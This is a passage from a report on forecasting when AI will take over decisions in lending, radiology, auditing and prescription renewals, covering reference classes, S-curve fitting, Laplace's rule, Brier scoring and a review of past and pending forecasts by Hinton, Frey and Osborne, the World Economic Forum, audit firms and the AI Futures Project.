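Leaving out the unfinished cases inflates the estimate, and so does counting them as if they had finished today.

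| Treatment of the five unfinished cases | Events | Case-years | Chance within five years | Chance after the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the years they have waited | 5 | 100 | 22% | 46% |
| Pretend they finished today | 10 | 100 | 39% | 66% |
| Leave them out | 5 | 30 | 57% | 80% |

Leaving them out more than doubles the base rate and changes the forecast from "probably not" to "very likely". Kahneman's team would have made the same mistake if it had heard only about the curricula that other teams finished.

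The adjustment can also introduce errors. A legal waiver can't count as an indicator if every case in the class already had one. Indicators tend to occur together, too. For example, a company that gets a waiver to let AI treat patients will often buy insurance for it because of the waiver. A second indicator of the same strength would raise the probability from 46% to 72% only if it were independent of the first.

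An expert's intuitive forecast also needs to be adjusted toward the average for similar cases. In the invented class, the average wait is 20 years (100 case-years for 5 events). Suppose an expert expects a particular handover in three years, and has shown that she can tell which of two fields will move first 60% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky's rule puts her skill at 0.2, so the forecast moves 20% of the way from 20 years to three, which gives 16.6 years. If she were right 90% of the time, the forecast would be 6.4 years. Almost nobody has forecast enough handovers to know how accurate they are.

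Cases vary widely around any such average. At a rate of 0.05 per year, a fifth of cases make the move within about 4.5 years and half within 14, while a fifth have still not made it after 32.

### Why early growth says little about the ceiling

A forecaster with few finished cases might turn instead to the new technology's own early figures and fit an S-shaped curve to them. Unfortunately, those figures carry almost no information about where growth will stop. In the symbols used earlier for the logistic curve, the share using a technology grows at

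$$S' = b\left(1 - \frac{S}{K}\right)S$$

The ceiling $K$ affects growth only through the term in brackets. When AI decides 2% of cases, that term is 0.98 if the ceiling is 100% and 0.90 if the ceiling is 20%. A slightly higher speed $b$ hides the difference, as in these two invented curves:

| Year | Share decided by AI, ceiling 100% ($b=0.69$) | Share decided by AI, ceiling 20% ($b=0.78$) |
|---|---|---|
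| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| 6 | 39% | 17% |
| 10 | 91% | 20% |

Someone with three years of survey data couldn't tell these apart. One curve passes 50% in the seventh year and the other never does.

More data wouldn't necessarily help. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, construct curves that match exactly until they approach their ceilings, so even perfect early measurements can't distinguish a ceiling of 0.5 from one of 5. The first users may also differ from later ones. If the insurers that automate first handle mostly broken windscreens, we can't use the growth of automation among them to predict how fast insurers will automate injury claims.

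Fitted curves typically set the ceiling too low. They tend to put the turning point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level, which is roughly what a person would guess knowing only the current level. Sandberg and colleagues therefore treat an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to expect growth to stop abruptly. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, describes a study of 35,000 simulated fits and similarly advises preferring the fit with the highest ceiling. But Freddie Mac made the opposite error, setting the ceiling for its mortgage software too high.

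The rules are a better source for the ceiling. If a state requires a clinician to make every denial, and a tenth of requests are denied, AI can settle at most 90% of requests, however fast its use is growing. The rules don't show when AI might reach that ceiling. *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (2026) treats level and timing as separate questions, and calls forecasting for a product with no adoption history an unsolved problem.

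### One question, two classes

Suppose a trial in 2027 shows that AI renews routine prescriptions as well as physicians do. What is the chance that ten years later AI decides at least half of such renewals? The ten years start when AI is shown to be capable, so the ECG now qualifies as a past case.

Renewals resemble loans in that they are numerous and cheap, most are approved, and software can refer the doubtful ones to a person. Credit scoring took about 20 years to reach the halfway point and mortgage underwriting about six, so together they give two events in about 26 case-years.

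Renewals also resemble other medical readings, where a doctor traditionally signs and a patient bears any harm. ECG software has gone 35 years without an event since the best programs nearly matched cardiologists, and the eye exam had gone five when the data ended. Together they give 40 case-years with no events.

A base rate of zero would imply that the handover can never happen. A common remedy is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After $s$ successes in $n$ tries, the chance of success on the next try is

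$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

Each case-year counts as a try, and the estimate falls a little after every year without a handover. Applied to both classes, the rule gives these answers:

| Reference class | Events | Case-years | Chance next year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine lending decisions | 2 | 26 | 11% | 62% |
| Medical readings | 0 | 40 | 2% | 20% |
| Both together | 2 | 66 | 4% | 35% |

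Both reference classes are reasonable, but choosing one over the other triples the forecast. Kahneman and Tversky noted that a broad class has more cases but mixes unlike things, while a narrow one may have too few cases to show the range of possible outcomes.

The estimate for the narrow class depends on a single case, the ECG. Without it, the ten-year chance would rise from 20% to 62%, because five years without a success are too few to move Laplace's rule far from its starting assumption of a 50% chance of success on the first try. Davidson (2021) faced this problem in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thought the starting assumption was far too generous, and a first-year chance of 1 in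 300 lowered the result to 4%. Counting researchers' years of work instead of calendar years gave 8%, and counting computing power gave 15%. The forecast is old, but it shows that the choice of what to count can matter as much as the choice of class.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that every main interpretation of probability has a version of it, including the one that treats probability as a degree of belief, not just the one that defines it as a frequency. A forecaster who calls 62% a personal judgment therefore still faces the problem.

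According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for a single case. An insurer predicting which of 10,000 claims will go to appeal can check which ways of grouping claims give accurate predictions. There are too few professions to test groupings this way. For prescription renewals, it is more honest to publish both 20% and 62%, with the reasons for leaning toward one. If a developer or insurer agreed to take responsibility for the software's errors, as Freddie Mac did for loans, that would be a good reason to lean toward 62%.

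### Does the past apply to AI?

All of these estimates assume that AI will spread somewhat as earlier software did, but there is a serious case that it will spread faster. Anthropic (2025) reports that 40% of American employees used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023, and that AI reached adoption rates in two years that took the internet about five. AI runs on computers that offices already own, and people can use it by typing or speaking. An insurer can add a language model to its claims system without new equipment, whereas an eye clinic had to buy a camera. The models also improve within months, while the mortgage software took years to improve.

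*Toward a new AI winter* (2026) cites a study of one American university where AI adoption outpaced classical benchmarks by a factor of 2.34. If the same factor applied to the invented rate of 0.05 a year, the five-year chance would rise from 22% to 44%. But how quickly students and staff choose to use a chatbot is a poor guide to how quickly institutions will stop requiring a human signature. Anthropic's figures have the same limitation, and they come from a company that sells the product.

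However, most of the delays in the historical cases had little to do with the quality of the software. Lenders waited for cheaper approvals and compatible systems, and cardiologists still confirm ECGs because they are responsible for the result. Many AI researchers also seem to expect a long gap between ability and use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey whose median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but the full automation of labor only in 2116. I would not put weight on these dates, because the previous survey, in 2022, put the second one 48 years later.

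The two arguments concern different parts of the wait, so a forecaster can apply each to its own part. Suppose an earlier handover took 12 years, with five spent buying equipment and improving the software and seven spent settling laws, contracts and trust. If the technical part goes five times as fast for AI, the total falls to eight years. Even if that part took no time, the total would still be seven years. It would fall much further only if AI also sped up the second part, for example by making it look negligent not to use it.

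The claim that AI is a special case also needs more proof than its supporters usually offer. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* links overoptimistic forecasts to people's tendency to treat their own problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) sets a sensible test: an unbiased assessment of the particular case should either match the outside view or include clear evidence of why the risks differ.

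Advocates of the outside view admit that it rarely predicts unprecedented outcomes, and Flyvbjerg concedes that good reference classes are hard to find for unfamiliar technologies. Kahneman and Tversky answer that a fallible forecaster who tries to catch the few exceptions will wrongly label many ordinary cases exceptional. That is a good reason to be cautious about calling any one field an exception, but it is weaker if AI is an exception that affects every field at once, because forecasts based on past cases would then all be wrong in the same direction.

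How much to adjust the historical rate therefore depends on who has to approve the change. An insurer that wants software to pay claims for broken windscreens needs hardly anyone's permission, so a rate well above the historical one seems reasonable. An American hospital that wants software to clear mammograms alone has to wait for a change in federal rules, and better software shortens that wait only if it convinces the people who write the rules.

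## How accurate have forecasts of this kind been?

A forecaster who gives both 20% and 62% for AI taking over routine prescription renewals, as the last section did, will eventually learn which number was closer. To learn whether her forecasts are any good in general, she has to score many of them the same way. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

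$$\text{score} = (p - o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability she gave, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. If she gives 90% to something that fails to happen, she scores 0.81. If she says 50%, she scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 would do better to say 50% every time. On the renewals question, the 62% forecast will score 0.14 if the handover happens and 0.38 if it doesn't. The 20% forecast will score 0.64 if it happens and 0.04 if it doesn't.

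The score also rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is $q$, a forecaster who says $p$ can expect to score

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

A forecaster can't change the last term, which is luck, and the term before it is smallest when she says what she believes. If she correctly believes 70% but says 90% to get attention, she adds 0.04 to her expected score.

A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, because even if a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave 70% to 20 events, anywhere from 10 to 18 of them could unsurprisingly happen.

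Good scores can also come from easy questions. Suppose that every January since 1991 a forecaster had given a 2% chance that hospitals would start trusting computers to read heart tracings on their own that year. Her average score would be 0.0004, which is excellent, but she would have shown no insight. The scores below are therefore meaningful only when compared with what someone could have scored with little effort.

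### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to The New Republic, he called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten.

Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice turned out worse than the prediction. American radiologists spend five or six years in residency, so if hospitals had stopped taking new residents in 2016, there would have been no new radiologists after about 2021 or 2022, when demand was rising fast. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports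 that caseloads grew 25% between 2018 and early 2025, while the number of active radiologists in the United States grew only about 10% in a decade.

Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Gans gives $520,000, which is probably the previous year's figure. A recruiting platform counted 7,469 open radiology jobs in May 2026, and residency programs offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology employment to grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

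The prediction about ability is harder to score. If "completely obvious" means at least 95%, the five-year version scores 0.90 or worse, because no software in 2021 was better than radiologists at reading scans in general. The ten-year version came partly true. The best software roughly matched radiologists at the first reading of Swedish mammograms, and a chest X-ray program in Denmark missed fewer abnormal images than the original reports had. But the writer Deena Mousa, quoted by Gans, found in 2025 that most radiology models still detected only a single finding in one type of scan. Hinton has since conceded that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and was wrong about the speed, though he thinks he was right about the direction (The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*).

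Better software alone would not have made Hinton right about jobs. Diagnosis takes only about a third of a radiologist's time, by the figures Gans cites, and Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Gans and two colleagues examined Hinton's claim in their book *Prediction Machines* and listed five tasks that would stay with people for some time, including deciding when to overrule the machine. Their forecast, based on what radiologists do all day, has held up so far.

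Gans goes further and argues that if radiologists are thriving when their job looked the most exposed, other jobs should be safer too. That is true only of jobs with similar protection, and no payment rule requires a licensed professional to look at a claim for a broken windscreen. Employment is also a poor measure of who decides, since a hospital could hire more radiologists and still let software clear the normal X-rays.

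### What the 94% for auditors meant

In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, of the University of Oxford, published estimates of how easily computers could take over 702 American occupations. Researchers labeled 70 of the occupations by hand as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne trained a statistical model on those labels and on nine features of each job, such as how much originality or persuasion it demands, and used it to estimate the probability that each occupation could be automated. The estimates were 94% for accountants and auditors, 98% for claims adjusters, 40% for judges and 0.4% for physicians.

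"The Future of Employment" (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated a 94% probability that machines could technically do the work of accountants and auditors, perhaps within "a decade or two". It did not estimate how many jobs would be lost. Many readers took the figure as a forecast of layoffs, which proved wrong because employment rose. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.28 million accountants and auditors in 2012 and about 1.58 million in 2024. A 94% forecast that most of those jobs would vanish in ten years gets a Brier score of 0.88, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

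Frey and Osborne's forecast can't be scored as they wrote it, because there is no agreed test of whether a job *could* be automated. The second of their two decades also runs until 2033, and the AI agents that audit firms introduced in 2026 make their claim about what could be automated look more plausible than it did five years ago.

Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations has proved misleading. It rated medicine as nearly immune to automation, yet software has screened diabetic patients for eye disease without an eye doctor since 2018, while no audit firm has publicly let software reach an audit's main conclusions. An occupation can be hard to automate as a whole and still contain one narrow decision that is easy to hand over to software. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn allowed for the mix of tasks within each job and estimated that 9% of American jobs were at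 high risk of automation, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47%.

In March 2015 the World Economic Forum surveyed 816 executives and experts, mostly from information technology, about when new technologies would become mainstream. *Deep Shift* (2015), its report on the survey, found that 75.4% expected AI to perform 30% of corporate audits by 2025, and 78.2% expected driverless cars to make up 10% of cars on American roads by then. Neither happened. Treating these shares as probabilities is generous, since they only count how many people expected each outcome, but even then their Brier scores are 0.57 and 0.61, much worse than the 0.25 from a forecast of 50%.

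The survey also reported the average year in which respondents expected each change, excluding those who answered "never". This is the same mistake as dropping unfinished cases from a reference class, and it makes every date too early. Many respondents also had a stake in the technology because they worked in the industry that would sell it, and the head of a software trade group chaired the council that ran the survey.

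### Abilities that arrived early

Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about what AI can do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts and others superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 of the 172 questions.

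In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores were 0.95 and 0.84, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. On three other tests of AI, superforecasters gave the results that occurred an average chance of about 12%, and experts about 30%.

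The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Those forecasts depended on someone building and paying for plants, so they are closer to forecasts of AI in hospitals than the olympiad forecasts were.

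Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

Forecasts made since then have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd, who writes about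 preparing for advanced AI, had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. He also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94% by September.

He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 AI had been improving faster than its long-run trend for about a year, and he couldn't tell whether that would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between the two trends, but the faster one continued. He also misread low test scores. On the early part of an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% is as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

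According to Todd, heads of AI companies forecast better than most, but erred slightly in the other direction by expecting developments too soon. Those they expected in six months took six to 18. If Mustafa Suleyman's February 2026 forecast that AI would automate most professional tasks within 18 months also took one to three times as long as he said, it would come true between August 2027 and August 2030. But Todd's rule comes mostly from forecasts of AI's abilities, and Suleyman's forecast is partly about what firms will let AI do.

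### Is there a pattern?

These results suggest that people expect AI's abilities to arrive later than they do and its adoption to happen sooner than it does. The table lists the forecasts in this section whose target dates have passed and that have a clear direction of error.

| Forecast | Subject | Forecasters expected it |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: AI reads scans better than radiologists in five years, perhaps ten | Ability | Too soon |
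| 2022 tournament: olympiad gold | Ability | Too late |
| 2022 tournament: three other AI tests | Ability | Too late |
| AI researchers, 2024: a major open mathematical problem | Ability | Too late |
| Todd and most of an expert panel, 2025: FrontierMath scores | Ability | Too late |
| *AI 2027* scenario, 2025: several measures of AI progress | Ability | Too soon |
| Hinton, 2016: no need for new radiologists | Adoption | Too soon |
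| World Economic Forum, 2015: AI performs 30% of audits | Adoption | Too soon |
| World Economic Forum, 2015: driverless cars | Adoption | Too soon |
| Expert panel, 2025: share of work tasks done with AI's help | Adoption | Too late |
| Superforecasters: revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Adoption | Too late |

Four of the six ability forecasts gave dates that were too late, and three of the five adoption forecasts gave dates that were too early. If each forecast were equally likely to be too early or too late, at least four in six would be too late about 34% of the time, and at least three in five would be too early half the time. These counts are therefore no evidence that ability forecasts tend to be late or adoption forecasts early. The four late ability forecasts also aren't independent, because they all missed the same burst of progress.

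Todd reports two of the exceptions, both about adoption. Most of the panel expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. The *AI 2027* scenario reverses the rule completely, since it predicted faster AI progress and lower revenue for the leading company than actually occurred. Most forecasters were about right in expecting little effect on total employment or economic output by now.

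Only three entries, Hinton's two and the one about audits, concern the four fields in this report. All three predicted the change too soon, including the one about AI's ability.

It seems more promising to divide the adoption forecasts by whether an individual or an institution had to act. The forecasts that were too low counted voluntary use, which an employee can start immediately on her own. Those that predicted change too early depended on an institution replacing a person who answers for mistakes, whether a radiologist, an auditor or a driver. This fits the history of computerized heart tracings, but it is a hypothesis fitted to five cases after the fact. Auditing forecasts that are still unresolved will test it.

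Questions on prediction platforms could test the accuracy of such forecasts faster, but very few concern these fields. Metaculus' *Will many radiologists be replaced by AI in 2025* (2025) ran for a year, and going by the employment figures above, the answer was no. The community around Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI hype, contributed the question, and nobody seriously expected a yes within twelve months. A low probability would earn a good score, but we would learn little from it, as with the 2% forecast for heart tracings.

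### How wording moves the date

AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the event is described. The 2023 survey discussed earlier, run by the research group AI Impacts, asked some participants when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median answer was 2047. It asked others when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median answer was 2116.

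An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the two dates should be almost the same. The 69-year gap can't show how long researchers expect society to wait before using the machines, because both questions are about what machines *could* do. Perhaps participants pictured a list of tests when asked about "every task" and a nurse or a judge when asked about "any occupation". Nobody answered both questions, so no participant had to reconcile the two dates.

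A newer source is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. In spring 2026 it asked when AGI would arrive, defined as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the desk tasks in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

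Those dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. That makes the overall chance of AGI by 2050 roughly 40% (80% of 50%), and an expert with these views would not reach even odds until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from different people's answers. The panel has also underestimated short-term progress. Experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

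The Forecasting Research Institute once misread the answers to one of its own survey questions. It had given a panel of experts slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each one matched events best. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, and the Institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who was sure that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would think it had almost no chance of being the most popular answer. The Institute corrected the report after readers objected, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

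### Auditing forecasts still to be scored

KPMG has made the boldest forecast in any of the four fields. *In This Critical Part of Audits, the Accountant's Role Is Shrinking Fast* (Maurer, Wall Street Journal, April 2026) quotes KPMG audit executive Thomas Mackenzie as expecting "next to no human beings" in routine testing of payroll, expenses, cash and similar items. KPMG planned a pilot for the summer of 2026 and full use of AI agents on certain tests in 2027. Its presentation showed no human team on routine testing within two to three years, so the forecast can be checked between April 2028 and April 2029.

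KPMG also said that people would still review the tests, collect data and assess risk. If an auditor reviews every test, the firm will be at delegation level 2, and the forecast could come true without AI deciding anything. To score it, an outsider would need to know how many staff hours go into routine tests and how many of the agents' results nobody opens. One public sign will be whether Mackenzie stops hiring graduates to create workpapers, as he said he would.

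Bloomberg Government's *AI Is Taking Over Audit Functions. Accounting Needs to Get Ready* (2026), an opinion article by James O'Dowd, connects the forecast to KPMG's decision to cut about 10% of its American audit partners. Partners don't do routine testing, though, so the cut is weak evidence that the forecast is coming true. O'Dowd's firm reviews AI risks for private equity investors, who take more interest when the threat looks large.

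PwC's target of using AI in every stage of its audits of 2026 accounts is due first. Shawn Panson, who leads the work in the United States, called this "our hope", according to Scottish Financial News' *PwC expects end-to-end AI audit automation within the year*, and expected one platform for the whole global firm up to 18 months later. PwC could meet its target, and EY its similar one for 2028, by giving auditors more tools, so success would be little evidence of whether AI or people make the decisions. Some Big Four leaders gave Maurer a more useful forecast, that agents would take over 20–30% of the human effort in a typical audit by 2029. Deloitte says AI will enhance auditors and not replace them, which would be hard to disprove.

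All four firms want to look modern to clients and recruits without alarming the regulators who inspect them. They lose little if an announcement turns out wrong, whereas Freddie Mac would have lost money on bad loans if its software had been worse than the company believed.

| Forecast | When to check | Forecaster's interest |
|---|---|---|
| PwC: AI in every stage of an audit | Spring 2027 | Sells audits, and the tools attract clients |
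| AI Futures Project: 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | January 2028 | Campaigns for a pause in AI development |
| KPMG: almost no people in routine testing | April 2028 to April 2029 | Sells audits and would save on junior staff |
| EY: agents support every stage | End of 2028 | Sells audits and has spent heavily on the technology |
| Some Big Four leaders: 20–30% of audit effort gone | End of 2029 | As for the firms above |
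| Frey and Osborne: machines able to do auditors' jobs | 2033 at the latest | Academic; a striking number brought fame |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan: organizations, more than AI's abilities, set the pace | No date | Founded a research group on this view |
| Beger, Korchi and Agten: rival accounts of a radiologist's job | 2035 | Two are radiologists, one works in health technology |

The last row is an example of experts disagreeing in a way that can be checked. In *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*, Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026) each separately wrote a job description for a radiologist in 2035, using the same template. They agree that the job will change but disagree about how. In 2035, a hospital could compare the three descriptions with its own job advertisement.

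### Two views from the same day

On November 10, 2026, two groups published nearly opposite forecasts for the next few years. One was *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. They expect that in 2027 there will be an AI that an AI company would prefer to its whole team of human researchers. They also give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks, and so able to automate all white-collar work. Both predictions assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If AI did surpass top experts by then, the capability date in all four fields would be no later than the end of 2027.

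Forecasts of this kind have erred in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, an estimate the two later raised to about 75%. Their next model underestimated the pace. In August 2026, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November, but Lifland and Kokotajlo now believe it is, based on METR's estimates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved one author's forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

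The group's frequent changes to its dates show that it is at least responding to evidence, but its current dates could easily shift again. The main new evidence is METR's estimate of the pace at one company, Anthropic, and METR would not be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues also say that they published in a hurry and may have made modeling errors. They want an industry-wide pause, and an early date makes the case for one more urgent.

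Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they think human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society, more than AI's abilities will. They see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones, and cite their own test, in which expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. The article launches STABL, a nonprofit they founded to study such bottlenecks, so they too have a stake in being right.

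Kapoor and colleagues give no dates or probabilities, so their view can't be given a Brier score. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts can be scored, although a single outcome will be little evidence of how accurate their forecasting is. If the AI they describe exists by the end of 2027, their 35% forecast will score 0.42 and their 65% forecast 0.12. If it doesn't, the scores will be reversed.

Both groups could also be right. AI might surpass the best auditors in 2027 while partners go on signing opinions, and reading at least part of the file, for another ten years. It would be much more useful for the groups to forecast a narrower question, such as whether agents will decide the results of most routine audit tests at a Big Four firm by April 2029, with people checking only samples. If each group published a probability for that, at least one of them would score badly.
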